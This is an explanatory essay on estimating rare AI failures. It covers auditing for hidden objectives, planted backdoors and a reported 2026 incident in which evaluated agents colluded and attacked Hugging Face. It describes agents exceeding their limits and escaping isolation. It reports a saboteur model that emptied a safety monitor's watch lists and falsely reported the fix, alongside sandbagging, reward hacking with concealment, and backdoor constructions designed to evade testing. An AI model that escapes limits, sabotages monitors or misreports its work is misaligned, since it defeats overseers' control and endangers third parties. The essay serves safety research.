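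The reader agreed that training isn't trying to trick anybody. But training searches for a network that scores well on a given objective and set of examples, and the reader thought most choices of these would produce a misaligned system. Developers would therefore need a security professional's suspicion when choosing them, before any adversary exists. Another reader pointed out that "the laws of training don't think back" and "the minds that training creates don't think back" are separate claims.

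By the end, both sides agreed that training has no will of its own and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary. They still disagreed about how often training produces a misaligned AI, which is a question we can't answer by analogy with software.

Pope's 99% is also a claim about training runs, though it is easily mistaken for a claim about how a finished system behaves. Suppose an agent thinks of 500 plans for a task, and each has a 1% chance of cheating in a way the grader won't notice. If the agent picked a plan at random, it would cheat 1% of the time. If it picks the plan with the highest expected score, and cheating scores better than honest work, it will cheat whenever at least one of the 500 plans does, which is more than 99% of the time. The agent can do this without any ill will, and the flaw in the grader may have been there from the start.

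But an agent that has learned to avoid cheating will nearly always have an honest plan among the 500 and will choose it. So an agent's search turns a rare flaw into a common one only when exploiting the flaw serves the agent's goals. As Yudkowsky says, a search can find and exploit flaws with no attacker present, but Pope is right that this depends on what training has taught the agent to want.

Even if Pope's 99% success rate never changes, it may be too low. If a hundred developers each used the method once, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one of them would produce an AI with bad values. That AI could cause a disaster or simply be withdrawn, depending on what it can do and who notices the flaw.

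### The agents of 2026

The chatbots Pope described in 2023 mostly answered one message at a time. By 2026, companies were running agents that could work on a task for hours, and a few found ways past the limits people had set.

The most serious case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Attackers broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that the attackers were probably a swarm of its own agents, whose cybersecurity skills it had been evaluating. OpenAI and METR each published a report in August. According to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

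METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Motives are hard to establish, and an agent's written reasoning may leave out part of what led it to act. Still, the finding suggests that the agents were focused on the test they had been given and used Hugging Face's systems as a means to that end.

This is close to what Yudkowsky warned about. There was no human attacker, and the agents reached flaws in a real company's defences while working on something else. Pope's remark about ChatGPT is also out of date as a description of what AI systems do, because these agents did move towards a situation in which they broke the rules.

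It doesn't refute his claim about training, though. The agents acted after training had produced them, and Pope had always said that security habits are needed when dealing with a system that can think and respond. OpenAI had also given them a cybersecurity task that involved looking for weaknesses, though not Hugging Face's. An agent booking flights might never do anything similar.

The 700 out of 1,200 doesn't tell us how likely one agent is to join such an attack, because the agents were in contact and so were far from independent trials. Contact also makes a search more dangerous, because an agent that finds a way out can tell the others. Suppose each agent alone had one chance in a thousand of finding a way out. A single agent would almost certainly find no way out in a test, but with 1,200 agents there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Developers who intend to run agents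 in large groups therefore have to test them that way.

Figures from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, are easier to interpret. In 10 of its 122 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. If the runs were independent, the true rate is probably between 4% and 15%. A flaw that common isn't well hidden, but a set of ten runs would still show no unauthorized actions about 40% of the time.

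The 19 actions were also clustered in 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been spread at random, they would have affected about 18. An agent that had overstepped once may have been more likely to do so again, or a single unsanctioned plan may have taken several steps. Some tasks may also have given the agent more incentive to overstep. Any of these would mean that the average rate is a poor guide to the rate on a particular task.

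AISI found that agents stayed within bounds in 112 of 122 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a capable agent will take any opening it can find. But in the other ten, agents overstepped without an outside attacker, and a rate of 8% is far too high for an agent with access to anything important.

If alignment means doing what developers and users intend, the attack on Hugging Face was misaligned whatever the reason for it, because OpenAI didn't intend it. But people who ask whether these agents were misaligned or just pursuing their tasks under loose limits usually want to know whether the agents had an aim of their own that would survive better instructions and stronger barriers. METR's finding about the scorer points towards task-seeking, and nothing in AISI's totals points to a lasting aim of another kind.

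That is less reassuring than it may sound, because Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require an agent that hates anyone. AIXI, the theoretical agent that would seize its own reward channel, is also just pursuing the goal it was given. Pope replies that the basic remedy for bad habits in an AI is not to reward them in training, though he admits that this is hard when developers don't fully know what behavior they are rewarding. If agents learned that a high score counts however they get it, better rewards might remove most of the problem without a new theory of alignment.

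OpenAI could test the two explanations by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed copy of the original environment, with instructions that explain exactly how the scorer works and forbid the agents to touch any outside system. If the agents then stayed inside, loose limits and an unexplained scorer would account for most of what happened in July. If many of them still broke out, even though they already knew how the scorer worked and had been told not to, they would have to have some other goal. Staying inside would be weaker evidence if the agents had recognised the exercise as a test.

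## Can the rate of failures too rare to observe be estimated?

By the rule of three, developers need three billion clean tests to show that a system fails on fewer than one input in a billion. If they can run only 65,000, they will almost certainly see no failures whether the true rate is one in a billion or one in a billion billion. But developers can often learn more from a test than whether the system passed. They may be able to measure how close it came to failing, or choose tests that make failure more likely and correct for that choice when estimating the failure rate.

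Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the problem a precise form. A model *M* receives an input *x* from a known mix of inputs *D*, and *C* is a property that the output either has or lacks, such as containing a command that deletes a database. The task is to estimate

*p* = Pr[*M*(*x*) has property *C*, when *x* comes from *D*]

when the testers can afford *n* runs and *p* is far smaller than 1/*n*.

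Such small probabilities matter because some models answer billions of queries, and because inputs that are rare in *D* can become common in use. If *p* is one in a trillion, the model would still fail on at most one query in a thousand even if some inputs became a billion times as common. But a small *p* does not protect against an adversary who can send a bad input every time.

### One question, ten thousand answers

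A language model usually picks each word-piece of its answer at random, according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can get different answers. A failure rate of one in 10,000 could therefore mean that one prompt in 10,000 always gets a bad answer, or that every prompt gets a bad answer once in 10,000 tries. In the second case, anyone who repeats a prompt 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting a bad answer at least once.

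Wu and Hilton studied rare inputs, and made their models always pick the most likely next token so that only the input varied. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues studied rare outputs to a fixed input. They asked five models 313 harmful questions, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards, and had another model judge the answers.

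| Model | Questions with a harmful answer when the model always picks the likeliest word-piece | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some questions reportedly produce harmful answers only when the model is sampled 10,000 times or more. An evaluation that collects one answer to each question would miss nearly all of these harmful answers.

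Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, a question that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of being counted in the last column. But the judge flagged only 18% of the questions for Olmo-3-7B, so if its mistakes are spread evenly, it wrongly flags fewer than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Mistakes that rare can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless the judge makes mistakes much more often on Llama's answers.

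### Importance sampling

Testers can estimate a small probability by drawing the bad cases much more often than they occur and then giving each one less weight. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The chatbot that gives bad advice only about drug doses does so in 10% of conversations about them. Those are one conversation in 10,000, so its overall failure probability is one in 100,000, and a thousand ordinary conversations would have only a 1% chance of showing a failure. If testers instead make half of their thousand tests dose questions, about 50 will fail. Dose questions are 5,000 times as common in these tests as in real use, so each failure is given a weight of 1/5,000. The weighted failures add up to 0.01, and dividing by the thousand tests gives the correct probability of one in 100,000.

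In general, if the testers draw inputs from a mix *Q* instead of *D*,

*p* = the average, over inputs from *Q*, of (*D*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)) × *C*,

where *D*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities of the input in each mix and *C* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The formula is exactly right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong if the testers have focused on the wrong kind of conversation. Suppose the chatbot also fails in one in 50,000 of its other conversations, so the true rate is about three in 100,000. The 500 ordinary conversations in the test have a 99% chance of missing these failures, and the estimate will then be a third of the true rate. In the other 1% of cases, a single ordinary failure counts as two, and the estimate will be nearly 70 times too high.

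Wu and Hilton used a computer to search for the bad inputs. They tested three small language models, with one, two and four layers (successive rounds of calculation), on eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words. The "failure" was a harmless event in which the model's most likely next word-piece was one particular word-piece out of 48,262. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts of each kind. They then chose target word-pieces with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about 65,000 runs to estimate those rates.

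One of their importance-sampling methods calculates how much each word-piece at each position raises the target's score, and samples the helpful ones more often. The other takes a random walk through possible texts, replacing one word-piece at a time, so it can find word-pieces that have an effect only in combination. Finding these combinations mattered more in the larger models. In four-layer models, the random walk's estimates were typically off by a factor of about five.

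To estimate how often a model gives rare bad answers to a single question, Angell and colleagues needed examples of those answers, so they altered the model to refuse less often. They measured the average difference between its internal activity when it read harmful requests and when it read harmless ones, then partly removed that pattern while the model wrote. The original model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word), so they can calculate how likely it was to write exactly the same text as each of the altered model's answers.

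Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the altered one gives it once in five, with each harmful text 2,000 times as likely as before. Five hundred draws from the altered model yield about 100 harmful answers, and each is counted as 1/2,000 of an answer to correct for the change in likelihood. The total is 0.05 in 500 draws, which gives an estimated rate of one in 10,000 for the original model. If the 500 draws came from the original model instead, they would include no harmful answers 95% of the time.

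The altered model raises the probability of real texts by different amounts, and one text with a very large weight can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the altered model with the original, or used the altered model for only the first part of each answer. They claim their method can match plain sampling with as little as 5% of the draws.

Their main check compared a thousand draws from the altered model with 10,000 from the original, and most of the estimates agreed. But they left out questions for which the original gave no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, as usually happens when the true rate is well below one in 10,000. So the check supports the method down to roughly that rate. They also publish much smaller estimates that plain sampling can't confirm, such as five in a trillion for Phi-4 on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender.

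For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the same question was zero. But when another model reworded the question without trying to trick Qwen, one version got a harmful answer 14% of the time. Angell and colleagues tried 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions and found that rewording often changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. A tiny rate for one wording is therefore poor evidence of the rate when other people ask for the same thing in their own words.

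### Extrapolating from near misses

Importance sampling can't estimate the probability of a failure if nobody can find an example of it. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a one-way hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit hash is infeasible, but its probability can be estimated as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. They hope that similar reasoning about a model's internal activity could eventually give the probability of a failure without an example of it. That would be valuable for a model that behaves well until its input contains convincing evidence that it is in real use, since testers may be unable to produce that evidence.

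Their first attempt uses the list of 512 numbers from which each model calculates its final scores. They divide the list for each sampled text into two parts, *a* and *b*, that are uncorrelated across the samples. They then combine every *a* with every *b*, which turns *n* samples into *n*² artificial ones, and estimate

*p* ≈ (number of pairs *aᵢ* + *bⱼ* that produce the target) / *n*².

Suppose the target appears only when two parts, *a* and *b*, are both unusually large, and each is large in one text in 1,000. In 10,000 texts the testers would see each about ten times, but probably never both together. Pairing every *a* with every *b* produces 10 × 10 = 100 hits among 100 million combinations, or one in a million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. If a large *a* made a large *b* fifty times as likely, the true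 rate would be one in 20,000, and the testers would still have a 61% chance of never seeing the target in their sample.

Wu and Hilton found that the method improved with more samples but then levelled off, which suggests that the assumption of independence was at fault. They also tried simply fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. Converted from their average squared errors, the typical factor by which each method missed was:

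| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activity | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, positions treated separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 6 | 5 |

These figures make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates for each target using the true rates of the other targets. A developer with a real model wouldn't have those rates.

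Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from a small set of questions to a much larger one. They first measure how likely the model is to give a bad answer to each question, even if it hasn't given one yet. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of questions increases. If *Q*(*n*) is the probability that only one question in *n* exceeds, they assume that

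−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*b*)

for large *n*, and choose *A* and *b* to fit the ten highest values in the test. The formula comes from extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers also use to predict floods.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 questions and finds that one in a hundred has a probability of a bad answer above 10⁻⁸, and one in a thousand has a probability above 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of questions grows tenfold, and according to the formula it will keep halving. The worst of 10,000 questions should therefore have a probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. The developer has probably seen no bad answers in testing, but can expect 100,000 questions to include one that gets a bad answer about once in ten tries.

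Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share rose to 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities rather than just the highest.

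But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer wouldn't know whether their own forecast was in the 72% or the 28%.

In most of these tests, a "bad answer" meant one fixed sentence, because a computer can calculate its probability without drawing thousands of answers. But a model could give the same instructions in other words, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing at least 100 answers to each question and searching them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues' weighted draws could reduce the computation needed for this more realistic test.

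They had similar success with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's own data elsewhere. They caution that a model's choice between two written options may not reflect what it does in open-ended work.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, while going from a thousand questions to a billion is a millionfold increase. The questions in the test and the forecast also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study users who change what they ask, or adversaries who adapt to the model's answers.

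### Reaching a rare event in steps

A coin lands heads thirty times in a row about once in a billion attempts. Nobody needs a billion attempts to work that out, because each toss has a probability that is easy to measure. If testers have a score *s* that rises as the model gets closer to failing, they can choose levels *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on up to the failure level *L*ₖ, and multiply in the same way:

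*p* = Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₁] × Pr[*s* ≥ *L*₂, given *s* ≥ *L*₁] × … × Pr[*s* ≥ *L*ₖ, given *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁].

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to Wu and Hilton's three models. They rank samples by margin, which is the target word-piece's score minus the highest score of any other word-piece. They start with 2,000 samples of the model's internal activity, keep the 40% with the largest margins, and copy those until they have 2,000 again. They then make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that take its margin below the cutoff for that round, and repeat until the target has the highest score. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, because 0.4²³ is a little less than a billionth.

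The search changes the model's internal activity instead of the text because that activity can be adjusted by tiny amounts, while a token can only be swapped for another. But the search may end at a pattern of activity that no text would produce.

On a measure that penalises high and low estimates about equally, their method had average losses of 17, 51 and 28 on the three models, where lower is better. Wu and Hilton's recombination method had losses of 67, 54 and 47. Recombination did better on all three models on a measure that penalises low estimates severely, because it tends to estimate too high. Importance sampling did worst on both measures, although it had done best in Wu and Hilton's tests. It often found no text that produced the rarest targets, so it estimated their rate as zero. In the 2024 comparison, the adjustment based on known true rates had turned such zeros into reasonable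 estimates.

The new method takes about seven minutes per target on the two-layer model, compared with little more than a second for recombination. Its lead is also uncertain. The rarest "true" rates are based on about four occurrences in 4.3 billion runs, so they could easily be off by half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the targets seen least often, their method no longer led on every model when all rates were weighted equally.

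The estimate also depends on a guess about how often extreme activity occurs. For random strings of hexadecimal digits, one of the hardest kinds of text, the researchers tried a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Eleven of the twelve estimates were at least a thousand times too low, compared with one when they used their usual distribution, which allows more extreme values. They could choose between the distributions because they knew the right answers.

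A score can guide a search for a failure only if it rises as the tests get closer to causing that failure. FFmpeg crashed on slice number 65,535, but a crash detector would have given the same result for a video with thirty slices per frame as for a video with one. A tester who tracked the slice number could have used it to search for the bug, but would have needed a reason to track that number out of thousands. A language model that misbehaved only after one particular phrase would pose the same problem if its responses to other phrases gave no hint of the misbehaviour. Splitting would have no intermediate levels to use, and there would be no near misses to extrapolate from.

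All the estimates by Wu and Hilton and by Parulekar and Liu are for a single word-piece produced by a model with at most four layers. Nobody has shown that their methods work for an agent that takes hundreds of actions. For such an agent, it is much harder to define a failure, and harder still to define a score that measures how close the agent is to one.

### Behaviours seen exactly once

People who test software by fuzzing can use an older estimate, which Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose a fuzzer tries a million random inputs and records which path each one takes through the program. If 50 of the paths occurred exactly once, the chance that the next input takes a path nobody has seen is about 50 in a million, or one in 20,000. In general,

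chance that the next test shows something new ≈ *f*₁/*n*,

where *f*₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once in *n* tests.

Suppose any one of the million tests had been run last. It would have revealed a new path only if no other test had taken the same path, which is true of 50 of the tests.

Marcel Böhme brought this estimate into software testing in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). He treated a program's behaviours like species in a forest. An ecologist who keeps catching new kinds of beetle, with only one specimen of each, knows that many kinds remain. If every crash counts as a new behaviour, the chance that the next input causes the first crash is at most the chance that it shows any new behaviour.

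For a fuzzer that has found no crashes, this bound is often weaker than the rule of three, which would give three in a million here instead of 50. It is more useful when judging whether each result is correct takes a lot of work. Instead of judging a million results, a tester could examine one example of each path, and *f*₁/*n* would then estimate how often the program will take a path that nobody has examined. This works only if everything that takes the same path is equally right or wrong. The assumption fails in the kettle shop, where orders for one kettle and for minus one take the same path. For an AI agent, the testers would have to decide what counts as the same behaviour, and a coarse classification would make the agent look safer than it is.

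The estimate also depends on the tests being random draws from one fixed source. Most modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it to make more inputs, so they get better at finding new behaviour as they run. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz found that the standard estimates are substantially too low for these fuzzers. Someone who relied on them to decide when to stop might stop orders of magnitude too early. Even a correct estimate applies only to the fuzzer's next input, and an attacker chooses inputs differently.

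### The cost of the next bug

In *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* (2020), Böhme and Brandon Falk measured how quickly new bugs become harder to find as a search continues. They ran two fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time, but finding additional bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, perhaps twice as many for each new bug.

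If one machine finds five bugs in a day and each further bug requires doubling the number of machines, finding fifteen in a day takes 1,024 machines. This happens when bugs differ enormously in how often random inputs reach them. For example, if the first bug turns up once in a thousand inputs, the next once in two thousand, and the next once in four thousand, each doubling of effort finds roughly one more bug. In Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian, by contrast, all million bugs were equally hard to find, so ten times the effort found nearly ten times as many.

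On these figures, a defender with ten times an attacker's budget would find only three or four more bugs than the attacker. When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, its owner can't conclude that few remain, since doubling the budget once more may reveal another.

The exponential growth in the number of machines needed to find more bugs applies to searching with the same fuzzer. A different kind of search, such as Mythos Preview's reading of OpenBSD's source code, reaches bugs in a different order, so one of the first bugs it finds may be one that the fuzzer would need another thousand machines to find.

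## How can one find out what a test would have missed?

A pass is strong evidence only if the test would rarely have missed a flaw that was there. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass if flawed) / P(pass if sound).

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw, and a sound system always passes the test. If the test misses 80% of flaws, a system that passes still has a 44% chance of being flawed, or 0.8/(0.8 + 1). If the test misses only 1% of flaws, that chance falls to about 1%.

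False alarms also make a pass weaker evidence that a system is sound. If a test catches 60% of flawed systems but also fails half of the sound ones, a pass multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. That is the same reduction as a pass on the test that missed 80% of flaws.

The chance that a program had no faults before it was tested matters just as much. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, imagine 10,000 programs, of which 200 have no faults, and a series of tests that a faulty program has a 5% chance of passing. All 200 faultless programs pass, but so do about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being free of faults, even though the tests give 95% confidence that it has none.

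### Breaking a program on purpose

Software engineers can measure how much their tests miss by deliberately adding faults to the program and rerunning the tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes one small change to the code, such as swapping one arithmetic sign for another, and checks whether any test fails. It repeats this with many changes and reports the share that the tests caught.

Suppose the kettle shop's only test orders one kettle at $30 and expects a charge of $30. If the tool changes the program to add the price and quantity instead of multiplying them, the charge becomes $31 and the test fails. If the tool changes it to divide the price by the quantity, the charge is still $30 and the test passes. The programmer now knows that the test passes whether the program multiplies or divides, and can add one that orders two kettles.

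Some changes, such as replacing price × quantity with quantity × price, don't affect what the program does. No test can catch them, so somebody has to discard them or the tests will look worse than they are.

Mutation testing would not reveal the shop's actual fault, though. A tool can delete an existing check to see whether any test fails, but the shop never had a check for negative quantities. The OpenBSD crash also came from missing checks.

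People can do the same thing by hand. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no training in software who had AI agents build and review a platform for a healthcare practice. She didn't trust a test just because it passed, so her project deliberately recreated particular failures to confirm that the matching checks failed. The project's records support her caution. One audit had stopped running without reporting an error, and one report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 40 of 100 checks never ran and the other 60 passed, such a report would show a 100% pass rate. A check that never runs passes flawed and sound systems alike, so its pass doesn't change the odds that a system is flawed.

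### Planting faults to count the real ones

Fault seeding tries to estimate how many faults remain. Suppose a team plants 100 faults in a program, and testers who don't know where they are find 40 of them, along with 20 real faults. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, those 20 are about 40% of the total, so the program had about 50 real faults and about 30 are still there. The same reasoning applies when two people search one program and compare what they found. With numbers this small, the true total could easily be anywhere from about 33 to 76 because of chance alone.

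The estimate can be much further off if the planted faults are easier to find than the real ones. If the testers find 40% of the planted faults but only 4% of the real ones, the 20 real faults they found came from a total of 500, and 480 remain. They would report the same counts, 40 planted and 20 real, if both kinds were equally easy to find, so the testers can't detect the error from the counts.

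Bertolino and Strigini distrust fault seeding for complex software because people usually plant a fault by altering a statement or two, while many failures in large, mature systems come from subtler faults, such as two modules built on different assumptions about the data they exchange. One fault can also mask another, so the two together cause far fewer failures than either would alone. They find the method more believable for small procedures, where simple alterations may well resemble real mistakes, and suggest making it more realistic by comparing planted faults with known real ones.

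A test's miss rate also rises as developers fix the flaws it finds. Suppose a test always catches the same half of a program's flaws and never catches the other half. It misses 50% at first, but once developers have fixed the flaws it caught, it misses all the rest. One remedy is a better oracle, which checks the program's internal state as well as its output. Bertolino and Strigini recommend this because a program may miscalculate a figure and still happen to give the right answer.

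### Auditing games

AI researchers have begun to seed flaws in models. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden tendency, and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to give whatever answers it predicted a reward model, the network that scores answers during training, would score highly, even where the scoring was mistaken. They first trained it on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited other errors that were described in the documents but left out of this second stage of training.

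Four teams investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data worked out the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. They also got the model to reveal what it had been trained to conceal, for example by having it write the user's side of a conversation, where that training was less effective.

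Three of the four teams succeeded, a detection rate of 75%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 99%. The teams also all studied the same model, so their success is weak evidence that other hidden tendencies would be found.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an automated auditor that can play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one. Another agent found 7 of 10 tendencies planted in other models, but a person had to read through the many suspicious conversations it collected.

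In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 tendencies, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to coding problems. They planted each tendency in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. That produced 56 models. An automated auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about its tendency, succeeding if any guess was right.

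| Models audited | Auditor's tools | Tendency found | Chance of a flaw after a pass, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest group | Average of all tools | 22.2% | 44% |
| All | Chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
| All | Best tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| Easiest group | Best tool | 86.6% | 12% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule and assumes that a sound model always passes. That assumption is generous, because the auditor had to name ten suspicions about every model and so never passed any of them. AuditBench measures how well an auditor identifies a tendency in models known to have one. A developer with a new model also needs to know how often the auditor would wrongly flag a sound one.

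The best tool had another model write many openings of ordinary text, which the audited model then continued. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did less well. One that pushed the model towards honesty lowered the auditor's success to 22.3%, because the altered models often produced false confessions of misbehaviour. Some auditors also drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. When the planted tendency was to become increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, they read summaries that described exactly this but reported flattery instead.

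In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. One saboteur, asked to repair a crashing program that watched for dangerous AI behaviour, emptied the program's lists of what to look for and reported the problem fixed. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, and he classified all five correctly.

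The agent's report and average scores picked out only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but these were hard to spot among thousands of conversations in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved oddly. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Because there were only three saboteurs, finding all of them is still compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%. They were also easy to catch, because nobody had trained them to hide. Even so, one saboteur wrote in its reasoning that a request might be a test, and that refusing it could earn trust for later sabotage.

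Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may be harder to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team examined ten models. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, the team could not identify the sandbagging models from their outputs alone. Several other techniques looked promising only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues don't treat that as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during the game, and they say the game can't provide a quantitative guarantee.

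### Are planted tendencies like real ones?

A detection rate for planted tendencies is useful to a developer only if real ones are about as hard to find, and real ones may be harder. Researchers usually plant a tendency with brief extra training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of the network in ways that are fairly easy to read. A tendency that develops gradually throughout training may not produce such changes.

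Their results depended heavily on how the tendency was planted. Text completion worked extremely well on models trained with invented documents, perhaps because those models tended to reproduce something like the documents. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. In another case, the planted tendency was to praise the work of Anthropic's researchers. It was exposed when the auditor had the model write users' messages, because many of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic. An auditor that finds such traces has partly detected the planting, and a real tendency might produce the same behaviour without leaving them.

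But real tendencies can also be easier to find, because often nobody has trained the model to conceal them. OpenAI saw within about two days that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic. Anthropic also reports that one of its agents found behaviours in Claude 4 models that nobody had planted. The agent's miss rate for such behaviours is still unknown, because nobody knows how many others it overlooked.

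A better estimate could come from flaws that people discovered only after release. A company could keep its old models, give them to auditors who haven't heard about their flaws, and count how many of those flaws they find. These flaws would be real, though the sample would still leave out any that nobody has noticed.

### Flaws designed to escape every test

Someone who plants a flaw can also try to make it impossible to find. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson explained how to hide one from anyone who reads a program's source code. The Unix C compiler was itself written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to make each new version. Thompson altered the compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another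 change, which detected when the compiler was translating its own source and inserted both changes into the result. He could then translate this version once, install it, and delete both changes from the source. From then on, the compiler would add the password to the login program and both changes to every new version of itself, even though the source code of both programs was clean.

Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people who run code they can't trust. He was right about source code, but his tricks were still in the machine code, where a patient reader could find them. David A. Wheeler later worked out another check, rebuilding the compiler from its source with an unrelated compiler and comparing the results.

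Treutlein and colleagues had a similar concern. Anthropic uses its current models to help write code and training data for the next ones, and to assess them, so a model disposed to sabotage the company might be able to corrupt its successors.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some planted flaws can escape every efficient test. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor that lets it get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount. It sells this service to applicants.

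Their most general construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, it gives whatever answer the company wants; otherwise it behaves normally. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), no efficient tester without the key can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. "Efficient" here means the testing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A tester who reads the network's parameters may still notice the part that checks signatures.

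Another construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has every parameter and all the training data. It uses a simple network that computes a weighted sum of many cosines of the input, each with random coefficients, and bases its decision on whether the sum is positive or negative. The company draws coefficients that look random but share a secret pattern. Adding the secret key to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, this reverses the sign of every term and therefore the decision. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible to solve.

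Any efficient test will pass the corrupt version of this network almost exactly as often as the honest one. P(pass if flawed)/P(pass if sound) is therefore practically 1, so a pass barely changes the odds that the network is corrupt.

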